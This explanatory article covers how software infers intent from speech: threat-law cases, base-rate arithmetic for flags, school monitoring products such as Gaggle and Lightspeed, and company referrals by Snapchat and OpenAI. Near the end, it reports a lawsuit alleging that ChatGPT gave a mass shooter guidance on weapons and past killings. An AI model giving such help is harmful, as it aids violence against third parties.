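# Machine interpretation of intent in speech for consequential decisions

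## What it means for a machine to infer intent from words

Machine interpretation of intent is the use of software to judge, from a record of someone's words, what they mean or are likely to do. "Speech" here covers both spoken words, as in a recorded telephone call, and typed words, as in a private message or a school essay. The software may report that the speaker is making a threat, is planning a crime or holds a political view that the authorities distrust. Schools, police forces, prisons, armies and immigration officials act on such reports, and arrests, police visits and forced psychiatric examinations have followed.

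How often the software is right depends on what "intent" means, and people use the word in several senses. Courts distinguished these senses long before programs could process text, and the most useful case does not involve a computer.

On August 27, 1966, people at a public rally by the Washington Monument split into small discussion groups, and an 18-year-old named Watts joined the one on police brutality. When someone suggested that the young people there should get more education, Watts answered that he already had his draft classification and was due for an army physical that Monday, but was not going. If the army ever gave him a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights" would be "L. B. J.", President Lyndon B. Johnson. Watts and the crowd laughed. An investigator for the Army Counter Intelligence Corps was there, and his account of the remark became the evidence.

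A jury convicted Watts of knowingly and willfully threatening the president, a felony, and an appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969). It called his remark "political hyperbole", citing the political debate in which he made it, the condition he attached to it, and his listeners' reaction. The Court held that the government had to prove a true "threat". US law now defines a true threat as a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, and free-speech law does not protect such threats.

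### Three things called intent

Communicative intent is what a speaker means the listener to understand. Watts, on his lawyer's account, meant his group to understand that he did not regard black people as his enemy and that he opposed the president who would make him shoot them. A plan to act is a speaker's purpose of doing what the words describe, and the justices never had to decide whether Watts had such a plan. The mental state that a crime requires is a third matter. In threat cases, it concerns what the speaker knew, or chose to ignore, about how others would take the words. Any of these can be present without the others. A man can intend to terrify his neighbour without planning to touch her, and another can plan an attack while writing only about everyday matters.

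In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished what a statement conveys from its author's state of mind. Anthony Elonis had posted violent verses on Facebook about his estranged wife, the police, an FBI agent and an unnamed kindergarten class, along with disclaimers that the lyrics were fictitious. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, to ask how a reasonable person would expect readers to take the posts, and the prosecution argued that "it doesn't matter what he thinks." The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because that test left out Elonis's own awareness. Chief Justice Roberts noted that dictionary definitions of "threat" concern what a statement conveys, not the author's mind. He gave the example of an anonymous letter reading "I'm going to kill you", whose recipient has received a threat even if the writer wrongly believes it will be taken as a joke.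 A message can therefore be a threat without its author being guilty of a crime.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how aware speakers must be that their words are threatening before they can be found guilty. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to the singer Coles Whalen, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Amy Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that the justices voted seven to two for a recklessness standard, under which the speaker is aware that others could regard the words as threatening violence and delivers them anyway. That standard is easier to meet than one requiring the speaker to know how the words will be taken or to want them to frighten. Justice Barrett, in dissent, would have asked only how a reasonable listener would take the words. But her reasonable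 listener knows the "entire factual context", so even the test that requires the least evidence about the speaker's state of mind requires far more than the text.

A classifier is a program that puts a piece of speech in a category, such as "threat" or "no threat". When it receives only the words, its output is evidence of at most what the words convey, not what the speaker intended. Juries also infer a speaker's mind from his words, but they have other evidence too, such as whether the recipient had blocked him, what he said when the police asked, and whether he had sent two messages or two hundred.

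Wording alone also doesn't settle what a sentence conveys. In its comment on Counterman, the Harvard Law Review compares two remarks. The singer Adele, laughing on stage after several incidents in which people threw objects at performers, dared her audience to throw something and swore she would kill whoever did. Counterman wrote to Whalen that "staying in cyber life is going to kill you." At the Supreme Court hearing, Roberts read Counterman's line aloud and joked that he could not promise he had never said it himself. Adele's wording is the more threatening of the two, but any reasonable listener would have known that she was joking.

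### Making a threat and posing one

People whose job is to prevent attacks care mostly about whether someone plans to act. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat, which is an act of speech, from posing one, which takes the will and the capacity to do harm. Some people who make threats later pose one, many never do, and some people pose a threat without ever making one.

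There is strong evidence that attackers rarely threaten their targets first, at least when the targets are public figures. In a guide for investigators, the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, reported on all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent American, or approached one to attack, between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 assassins and attackers had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of the whole group had threatened either the target or a law enforcement agency, so a program that looks for threats addressed to a victim would have missed nearly all of them. But two-thirds had suggested that they were considering an attack, in what they told relatives, friends and colleagues or wrote in a diary.

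School records can show how many people who make threats go on to attack, which a study that begins with attackers cannot. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) covers 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools, in which staff had assessed a student as a possible danger. An attack followed in 10.9 percent of them, and 38 cases involved a serious injury. About a third of the threats that the school team had judged serious led to an attack, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others. Rates vary widely between studies. CNA (2026), a research organisation, cites two smaller ones, of 844 and 621 cases, that found attempted violence in 2.5 and 17 percent respectively. The school teams' judgments therefore help predict attacks, but the teams can talk to the student, and most of the threats they assess still do not lead to an attack.

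For this reason, professional assessors do not treat a threatening sentence as a forecast. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for local police, advises officers to act at the first sign of concerning behaviour, without waiting for an explicit threat, and to check what they learn against several sources. It adds that assessment "is not prediction".

### One tweet, two readings

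The English "Twitter joke trial" shows how much careful people can disagree about a single typed sentence. In January 2010 Paul Chambers, aged 26, was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster to Belfast to meet a woman he knew from Twitter. After snow closed the airport, Chambers told his 600 or so followers that it had a week and a bit to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!"

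Five days later an off-duty airport security manager searched Twitter for mentions of the airport and found the message. He passed it to his own manager, who graded it "non-credible", partly because Chambers had posted under his own name and was about to fly from the airport. Procedure still required a report to the airport police, who took no action except to tell the South Yorkshire force. Its officers arrested Chambers at work a week after the tweet. One investigating officer recorded that there was no evidence of anything beyond a foolish joke. Prosecutors nevertheless charged him with sending a message "of a menacing character".

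Magistrates convicted Chambers. The Crown Court upheld the conviction in 2011, finding the tweet "menacing per se" and reasoning that an ordinary person would be alarmed. The England and Wales High Court quashed it in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), after a second hearing of the appeal. The judges held that a message is not menacing if it creates no fear or apprehension in those who receive it, or who might reasonably be expected to see it. Chambers had not sent the tweet to the airport, none of his followers had reported it, and nobody responsible for security had treated it as urgent. The judges added that the tweet's "language and punctuation" did not fit a serious warning.

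The remark about punctuation matters to anyone who builds these systems. The judgment prints the tweet with "I am" and two exclamation marks, while Inforrm's *Case law Chambers v DPP Twitter joke case appeal successful* (2012), a report on a media-law blog, has "I'm" and one. The difference did not affect the outcome, but it shows that copying even twenty-odd typed words can change the features a court weighs.

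### From recording to action

Chambers's arrest resulted from a keyword search, a human review and a decision to act. Software now runs a longer version of that process on far more speech. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns a recording into a written transcript, which is sometimes translated. A keyword list, a trained classifier or a large language model then produces a flag, which is a report that a piece of speech needs attention. A person checks the flag, and someone acts on it. Typed messages need no recording or transcription.

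The recording would capture his voice and perhaps the laughter, but not the faces. If it started when he began speaking, it would also miss the comment about education that he was answering.

The transcript probably also omits the laughter, which the Supreme Court relied on in part, unless the ASR software marks it. Transcription also introduces errors. The usual measure, word error rate, gives every word equal weight, so losing the "not" in "I am not going" counts as one error, even though it reverses Watts's vow not to go, and his condition could be met only if he broke that vow.

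Unless the system worked in English, a translator would have to decide whether getting a man "in my sights" meant aiming at him or only spotting him, and readers of the translation might never learn that the phrase was ambiguous.

A keyword list would match "rifle". It would also match "kill" in Watts's next sentence, even though he was saying that nobody was going to make him kill his "black brothers". Keyword lists ignore grammar, so they can't distinguish making a threat from talking about one. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) gives the example of the word "threat" itself, which people can use to warn, to report what someone else wrote, or to condemn it. People misread words in this way long before computers. Justice Douglas, concurring in the Watts case, retold the story of a fifteenth-century innkeeper who promised to make his son "heir to the Crown",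 meaning his inn of that name, and was convicted of imagining the king's death and executed.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so what it counts as a threat depends on the instructions those people followed. In the dataset behind *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), a death threat counts as violent even if the author could not realistically carry it out, because it can still do psychological harm. That rule is reasonable for moderating a website, but it means that a flag from a classifier trained on such labels is no evidence of a plan to act. Many traditional classifiers also lose information before they analyse the text. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) lists the usual preparation steps, which include deleting punctuation and replacing emoji. These steps would have removed the exclamation marks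 that the High Court commented on in Chambers's case.

Large language models can take in whole conversations, and this helps. In *Words Like Knives* (2025), three models were significantly better at judging whether a message was problematic when they had the full conversation than when they had a single turn. They still scored only between 37.6 and 52.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Two of the models did worse when given negative background on the speakers' relationship, though knowing about the relationship ought to help. A good model might well read Watts correctly if it had the whole discussion at the rally, but the flagged sentence alone would give it his condition without his vow, the debate or the laughter.

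Human review, a person's check before anyone acts, can use only the information that earlier steps have kept. It is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A jury and two appeals judges had far more than a transcript to consider and still found against Watts. In Chambers's case, the reviewer judged correctly, but his report still went to the police.

The final decision is whether to act, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty in the earlier steps. A classifier may return a middling score and a reviewer may be unsure, but officers either visit the speaker's home or don't.

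### Why most flags are wrong

Even with perfect transcripts and sensible reviewers, the rarity of real threats would be a problem, because software that examines everything examines mostly harmless speech.

Take a million messages, of which 100 are real threats. The base rate, meaning how common real threats are among all the speech examined, is 0.01 percent. Let a classifier catch 95 percent of the threats and wrongly flag 1 percent of everything else. It flags 95 threats and misses five; the misses are false negatives. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless messages, which makes 9,999 false positives. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9 percent. In general, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, sets out:

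precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The developer of this classifier could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate, since it sorts about 990,000 of the million messages correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate. People who hear "95 percent of threats caught" and conclude that a flag is 95 percent likely to be right are committing the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. A flag is evidence of a threat, because it is 95 times as probable for a threat as for a harmless message, a ratio that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. However, the odds that a message is a threat before it is flagged are only about one to ten thousand.

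Even a perfect catch rate would raise precision only to about 1 percent. Cutting false alarms helps far more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, precision would be nearly 9 percent. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500. Precision also rises when threats are more common among the messages screened. If one message in ten were a real threat, 91 percent of the original classifier's flags would be right. The Florida schools were closer to that situation because teachers and classmates had already done the first sorting.

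A classifier with low precision can still be useful. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, scores each model by adding up the harm from false alarms and misses, and the best model changes with the base rate and with how much worse a miss is. By that formula, the classifier in the example is better than none only if a missed threat is more than about 105 times as bad as a false flag. A missed massacre is plainly that much worse than a wasted minute of a reviewer's time. The comparison looks very different if each of the 9,999 false flags means a night in a cell.

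The example's 100 real threats are messages that convey a threat, whether or not an attack followed. If attacks followed about one in ten of them, as in the Florida cases, about ten of the 10,094 flags would be for people who went on to act. The 43 assassins and attackers never threatened their targets, so people like them might not be among the 100.

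## School software that flags students' writing and voices

The best-known product for screening students in the United States comes from Gaggle, which searches what they write on their school accounts. Fortune (2025) put its reach at roughly 1,500 school districts and six million students. Lightspeed Systems sells a rival product, Lightspeed Alert. Both look for planned violence, bullying, self-harm and suicide, so their alerts include both threats and signs that a student needs help. In Vancouver, Washington, monitoring software flagged one student who had asked a search engine "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" and another who had written in an online diary about homophobic parents.

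### How an alert reaches a school

Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* states that the company examines school email, documents, chats, calendar entries and activity in the main web browsers. Monitoring follows the account, so it continues when a student logs in from home. In Connecticut, Bethel Public Schools' *Lightspeed Alert* warns families that the district's Lightspeed software will also report the searches of any relative who uses a device still logged in to the child's account. A flag therefore identifies an account, so someone still has to find out who was typing.

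Gaggle's software combines keywords, such as "suicide", "bomb" and "gun", with trained classifiers. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) said that its reviewers label past items as concerning or not relevant. A typical training set held 45 million of these items, and the company tested each new model on 25 million more. The labels record only what a reviewer thought of the text, not what the student meant or did afterwards.

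When the software flags an item, a member of Gaggle's Safety Team reads the surrounding text and decides whether it is a false positive. If the item looks worrying, a second reviewer judges how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school's contacts about concerns that can wait and phones them about immediate danger. The company has said it responds to the most serious incidents in around 15 minutes. If three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life appears to be in danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

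By Gaggle's count, its reviewers treat about one item in 28,000 as an incident and contact the police in about 0.41 percent of incidents. If that share applied to the 235,000 alerts that the company reported to the senators for a single year, its reviewers would have contacted the police about 960 times. This estimate excludes calls that schools make to the police themselves after receiving an alert.

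The reviewers are supposed to supply the context the software lacks, but they have little themselves. Gaggle hides students' identities from most of them to prevent bias, which also keeps them from knowing who a student's friends are or what happened at lunch. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026), a post on a law journal's blog, repeats critics' complaint that the company expects low-paid contract reviewers to process hundreds of incidents an hour, which at 200 an hour would leave 18 seconds for each.

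Lightspeed Alert grades its alerts low, medium, high or imminent. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert* lists the signs of an imminent threat: access to a weapon, a plan, specific details, or a goodbye letter. These signs point to a plan to act much more directly than a list of violent words does. For an imminent threat, Lightspeed's specialists phone each contact on the school's list in turn, and call the police if nobody answers. But human review is optional, and Lightspeed Systems' *Will human review monitor alerts outside of school hours?* mentions a version that relies on AI alone.

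Schools then decide how to respond. BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, a proposed rule for one school district, requires no action on low and medium alerts. A principal must look at a high alert by the end of the school day, or on the next school day if it arrives out of hours, and may close it as harmless. Only imminent alerts require an immediate response, and police take part "only when needed".

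Other schools act faster. Lurye (2025), in the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, describes two students at an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, who typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert had already flagged it, and another student, who had interviewed the teacher, said "they were taken away like five minutes later". If the two never sent the words, they communicated nothing to the teacher and so made no threat in the legal sense, though the words might still have revealed a plan.

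### The Fairview case

On August 22, 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends on a tool tied to her school email. They had been teasing her about her tanned complexion and calling her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

The message triggered Gaggle's software, and police arrested her the same morning. Simonson and Riess, in *Parents sue Tennessee governor and school district*, summarise the lawsuit's allegations about what happened next. Staff at the county's juvenile detention centre strip-searched her, put her in a cell and questioned her. She spent the night there, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. The school suspended her. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for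 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

Her mother, Lesley Mathis, has called the comments "wrong" and "stupid", but says the context showed that they were not a threat. Mathis later obtained the full chat, which included the teasing. The exact wording of the message is also uncertain, as it was with Paul Chambers's tweet. Simonson and Riess print it once with "we will kill" and once with "we kill", and the extra word makes a flippant reply sound more like an announcement.

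Tennessee law explains much of what happened after the flag. A 2023 law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under a "zero tolerance" rule, which Simonson and Riess date to 2021, districts must also expel for a year any student who makes such a threat. The state defines the offence as a threat that "a reasonable person would conclude" would lead to serious injury or to the deaths of two or more people, which seems to allow for jokes. But the school board argued in court that officials had to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious.

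Her parents and another family sued the school district and the governor in federal court. In November 2024 Judge Aleta Trauger declined to dismiss the whole case, holding that the families had a plausible claim that the suspensions violated the students' right to due process. ProPublica reports that she wrote that the board's reading of the law "leads to absurdity". She thought it should matter how implausible it was that a middle school student would kill all Mexicans, and she asked what the board would do about a girl who threatened to cast "a magical killing spell". Her ruling did not decide what had happened.

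Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school had not used the product as intended. He said it is meant to catch early warning signs before they become a police matter, and he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". He is right that the software did not cause the arrest on its own. The other family's son, aged 14, spent four days in custody after a classmate accused him of making threats, which he denied. That accusation did not involve software.

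But Patterson's answer leaves out his own company's role. If Gaggle followed its published procedure, two of its reviewers read the girl's message and the text around it and still forwarded it as a concern. Either they saw the teasing and thought the joke worth reporting anyway, or they did not read far enough back in the chat. Gaggle also sells alerts in a state where schools must report every threat of mass violence, so it can foresee that some of its alerts will lead to arrests.

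### How often the alerts are right

Companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the best public figures come from a school district that tracked its alerts. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the schools of Lawrence, Kansas, in one ten-month period. The Associated Press obtained the data through a public records request and found that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. These false alarms reached the schools even though Gaggle says its own staff review every alert first.

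Lawrence Public Schools had assured families that flagged words in stories or research would need no further action, but someone still had to review each flag. Natasha Torkzaban, a student, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff called students from a photography class to the principal's office because the software had flagged their pictures as containing nudity. It had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so only students with their own backups could show that the alerts were wrong. District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

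Some of the "non-issues" in the Lawrence count may have been real problems, because a student in trouble may persuade a principal that nothing is wrong. Some alerts that officials took seriously may have concerned students in no danger. The figures also don't measure how many troubled students the software missed.

Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" without explaining what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of everything the software scans, the claim is probably true but nearly useless, because 1 percent of the nine billion items Gaggle examined in the 2025–26 school year would be 90 million false positives. If it is a share of the alerts schools receive, the rate in Lawrence was dozens of times higher.

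An alert can have serious consequences even when nobody suspects a crime. In Polk County, Florida, officers told public school board meetings that the district's safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases. That is about one case for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows authorities to force a mental health evaluation on someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

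The officers' totals don't show whether the alerts helped or harmed most of the 72 children. The alerts did what their supporters hope for if most of the children were close to suicide, but did harm if the examiners found little wrong with most of them, since many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic, according to Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center. Polk County's 500 alerts are also hard to compare with Lawrence's 1,200. Polk has more than 100,000 students and averaged about 125 alerts a year, while Lawrence, a much smaller district, received nearly ten times as many in ten months. Differences in settings or counting methods probably explain more of that gap than differences between the children.

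### The lives that districts say they saved

Supporters point to cases in which an alert seems to have come just in time. One Friday evening the principal of Keene High School received a Gaggle alert about a student who might be suicidal. The district's computer records were down, so he, his assistant principal and the police chief raced to the school to find her parents' contact details on paper. They reached her mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills. The principal said he was sure the girl would otherwise have killed herself. Officials in Lawrence say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

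Some of the most useful messages came from witnesses. One student wrote that a girl had hidden a knife in a bus seat and meant to harm another student, and a second passed on a warning that someone planned to shoot up the school. This fits the finding that people who attack public figures rarely warn the target but often tell someone they know. Software that catches a warning may therefore flag a student who is trying to help.

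Gaggle claims that its alerts helped save the lives of 1,408 students in the 2020–21 school year. The company counted students who were planning or attempting suicide, but many of them would have survived without an alert, because most people who think about or plan suicide do not die by it and friends or parents sometimes step in. Cai concludes that existing evidence does not conclusively show that Gaggle reduces suicide, self-harm or violence, and notes that outsiders cannot verify the company's figures. A convincing study would compare similar schools with and without the software, ideally assigned at random, and count injuries and deaths instead of alerts. The study would need a very large number of schools because suicide is rare at school age.

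Lightspeed Systems advertises that 74 percent of school shootings followed online signs that its product could have identified. Even if the figure is correct, it leaves out the students who showed the same signs and never hurt anyone.

Monitoring can also harm students who never set off an alert. The Independent reports that Vancouver Public Schools accidentally gave journalists almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents in response to a records request. The documents had no password protection, so anyone with the link could have read them.

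An arrest that follows an alert can easily be mistaken for proof that the alert was right. According to Signegy's *The Beaumont Lockdown* (2026), a post on a blog that promotes PDF-signing software, a Gaggle alert sent Marshall Middle School in Beaumont, Texas, into lockdown just before 9 a.m. on March 3, 2026. Within about an hour, police had arrested a boy on a charge of making a terroristic threat. They found no weapon, and nobody was hurt. The post presents this as a real threat that police stopped in time, but it does not quote what the boy wrote, name a local source for the arrest or report what became of the charge. On that evidence, the alert may have either interrupted a plan or led to the arrest of a boy who had made a foolish joke.

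### The lawsuit in Lawrence

Nine current and former high school students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that searching their files violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Several had worked on the school newspaper. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from the monitoring to protect their confidential material, but that the plaintiffs say the district never did. The district denies censoring anyone. It argues that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school platforms and that a federal law on children's internet use supports the monitoring (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, 2025).

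By then Lawrence had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar service, without a school board vote. Its $162,000 contract with Gaggle, signed in 2023, had ended in the summer of 2025. The district then argued in court that the students had no grounds for ongoing relief, partly because it was phasing Gaggle out.

In October 2025, student journalists asked for records of the switch, including contracts, costs and internal messages. The district estimated that the requests could cover about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026), Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled in April 2026 that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act by failing to respond properly in time. In the main case, she dismissed the graduates' requests for an injunction, because the district's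 policies no longer apply to them, and removed the school board and individual officials as defendants.

In June Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* quotes her calling the district's conduct "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". She ordered weekly progress reports on the release of records, and in July she set the students' fees and costs at about $113,000. She did not rule in these orders on whether the monitoring was constitutional. A jury trial is due to begin on January 4, 2027.

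The records orders still matter for judging how far to trust the software. The Associated Press needed a public records request to count Lawrence's false alarms, and when a district changes vendors without telling the public, it is harder to learn whether the new product works any better.

### Microphones that listen for aggression

Some schools also monitor sound. In 2019 Jack Gillum and Jeff Kao of ProPublica tested an "aggression detector" that schools and hospitals had installed. It combined microphones from Louroe Electronics with software from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence. The software responded to tone of voice and ignored words, so it could not recognize a threat from what the speaker said.

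Gillum and Kao found that the device tended to treat rough, strained, fairly high-pitched sounds as aggressive. A student's coughing set it off, as did a clip of the raspy-voiced comedian Gilbert Gottfried, but some students' screams did not. Such a device may therefore flag a tired, hoarse teacher and miss a frightened child.

Newer devices also recognise words. Motorola Solutions' HALO Smart Sensor, a ceiling unit that schools install mainly to detect vaping in toilets, can also listen for signs of aggression and for set phrases such as a call for help. A fixed phrase is easier to recognise than anger, but students can shout it for fun. In 2025 two hackers showed that they could take over a HALO sensor and use its microphone to eavesdrop, and Motorola responded with a software update.

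### How school teams sort threats

Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues wrote guidelines in the early 2000s for schools that have to judge a student's threat. The guidelines separate transient threats from substantive ones. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or an outburst of anger with no lasting intent to harm, and the student can usually resolve it with an explanation and an apology. A substantive threat involves a lasting intent to harm, and its signs include a detailed plan, efforts to recruit accomplices and access to a weapon. If a school's team can't tell which kind a threat is, it treats the threat as substantive and protects the possible victims.

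To decide how to class a threat, a principal or another member of the team interviews the student, the target and any witnesses, and writes down the exact words and what the student says they meant. If the threat is substantive and very serious, the team also arranges a mental health assessment and involves the police. At Fairview such a team would have heard about the teasing from the other girls and would probably have classed the reply as transient. It would still have had to deal with the offensive remark and the bullying that prompted it.

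Cornell and colleagues first tried the guidelines in 35 Virginia schools, where staff resolved about 70 percent of 188 threats as transient. In follow-up interviews, principals knew of no threat that a student had carried out. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the guidelines made a difference.

In a later trial, published in 2012, Cornell, Allen and Fan randomly assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to wait. Among the 201 students who made threats, those in schools using the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling, roughly a third of the odds of a long suspension, and much lower odds of a transfer to another school. The trial measured how schools treated students, not whether the guidelines prevented violence, and Cornell was testing his own method. Still, Gaggle's claims lack controlled evidence of this kind.

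Sorting threats by seriousness helps only if the police take notice of it. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, ProPublica found that school officials had labelled most threat incidents "low level" with "no evidence of motive", and police had arrested the children anyway. According to a lawsuit, one of them was an autistic 11-year-old boy who said "Yeah" when another student asked whether he was going to shoot up the school. Police found him at a restaurant and arrested him. His juvenile court case was dismissed.

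## Companies that report private messages and chatbot conversations to police

A company that runs a messaging app or a chatbot can rarely ask a user what a message flagged by its software meant, whereas a school that receives an alert can call the student in and ask. The company can ignore the message, close the account or tell the police. If it tells the police, the first person to question the writer will probably be an officer.

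### A joke sent to three people

On January 29, 2025, a pupil at an elementary school in Washington, Illinois, closed a student teacher's laptop during class and erased her lesson plan. The 22-year-old teacher complained in a private Snapchat message to her boyfriend and two roommates, and wrote something about shooting the child or the school. About an hour later, sheriff's deputies arrived at the school.

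*Student Teacher Sent a Private Snapchat Complaining About Her Workday* (Edison, 2026) describes how a student teacher's private message reached the police. Snapchat's software flagged the message, the company reported it to the FBI, and the FBI alerted the county sheriff. Deputies arrested her for disorderly conduct and held her overnight. They concluded that there was no actual threat only after interviewing her and looking through her phone. Prosecutors filed no charges in court, but she lost her teaching placement. On body-camera footage she called the message "a joke" and "stupid", and pointed out that she had sent it "only to three people".

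This was an easy case under the test that the English High Court applied to Paul Chambers's tweet, because the three recipients knew her and the report came from software, not from any of them. Published versions of her wording differ, as they do for Chambers's tweet and the Fairview chat.

Edison calls the flag "entirely automated". Snapchat's policy lets the company give police information without a warrant when it judges that someone is in imminent danger. The software could establish at most that the message contained words about a shooting, but a company that sends the FBI an emergency report is saying it believes lives are at risk. If nobody at Snapchat read the message before the report, no person there had formed that belief.

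The deputies had good reason to hurry, since they had a report that an adult inside an elementary school had written about shooting. Keeping her in jail overnight is harder to defend, because an interview and a look at her phone were enough to settle the matter. The case went viral only in August 2026, according to *Snapchat shooting "joke" renews privacy concerns* (Ancell, 2026).

### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

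On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then drove to the town's secondary school, where she shot and killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. Twenty-seven other people were injured.

Eight months earlier, software at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had flagged her account for conversations that described gun violence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account and told no one outside the company. The classifier had therefore detected the danger, and the false negative came from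 the people who decided how to respond.

Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that staff had considered referring the account to the police but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

The employees who wanted to call the police reportedly saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". That is a judgment about the writer, while a test of planning depends on what the writer has described, and a person can pose a threat without describing a plan. The leaders may have been right that the risk was not imminent, because the attack was eight months away. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send a patrol car tonight, but months can pass between the first warning and the attack, so it is a poor test for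 deciding whom the police should know about.

Outsiders can't yet judge how clear the warning was. The contents of the conversations were still secret in late April, and British Columbia's premier said he had not asked about them, to avoid compromising the police investigation. There were other signs. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), Van Rootselaar had apparently made a game on Roblox, a platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting at a mall. She had also posted about guns on Reddit, and local police had been to the family home after she started a fire while on drugs. Police would have needed a referral from OpenAI to connect the fire with the chats.

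Hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. A fair test would compare it with every other account that OpenAI's staff debated and closed that year, and most of those users have presumably hurt nobody. No one knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found guns in the house, or they might have left after speaking to a teenager who denied everything.

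### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had refined its referral criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, although The Next Web presents her letter as announcing the lower threshold. The company now allowed for the possibility that a dangerous user might never discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

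If "several months" means the company revised its test before the attack, it missed a second opportunity. It had kept the conversations, and if its staff had reviewed the accounts they closed under the older test, they might have referred this one to police in time. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

In the letter, OpenAI made new commitments to provide a direct point of contact for Canadian police, periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence, and get better at recognising banned users who return. The last commitment responded to the discovery that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed her first. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public. Closing the first account had not alerted anyone who could have visited her.

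OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter dated April 23. Five days later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out how the company handles violence. Classifiers, blocklists and language models search conversations for possible violations. A trained reviewer then reads each flagged item with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because software can pick up warning signs "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

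The test has therefore moved from planning to risk, which is close to what the overruled employees said they saw. It still includes the word "imminent", but OpenAI must be reading that word more loosely than before, since it says it would now refer an account whose owner attacked eight months later.

### The lawsuits and the gap in the law

In March 2026 Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived with a severe brain injury, sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Her suit alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker guidance, including on which weapons to use and on earlier mass killings. A series of suits followed in California. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that these suits allege OpenAI's safety experts judged the account a credible risk of gun violence and the company overruled them. The cases raise the question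 of whether a company that reads a warning owes anything to the people it concerns.

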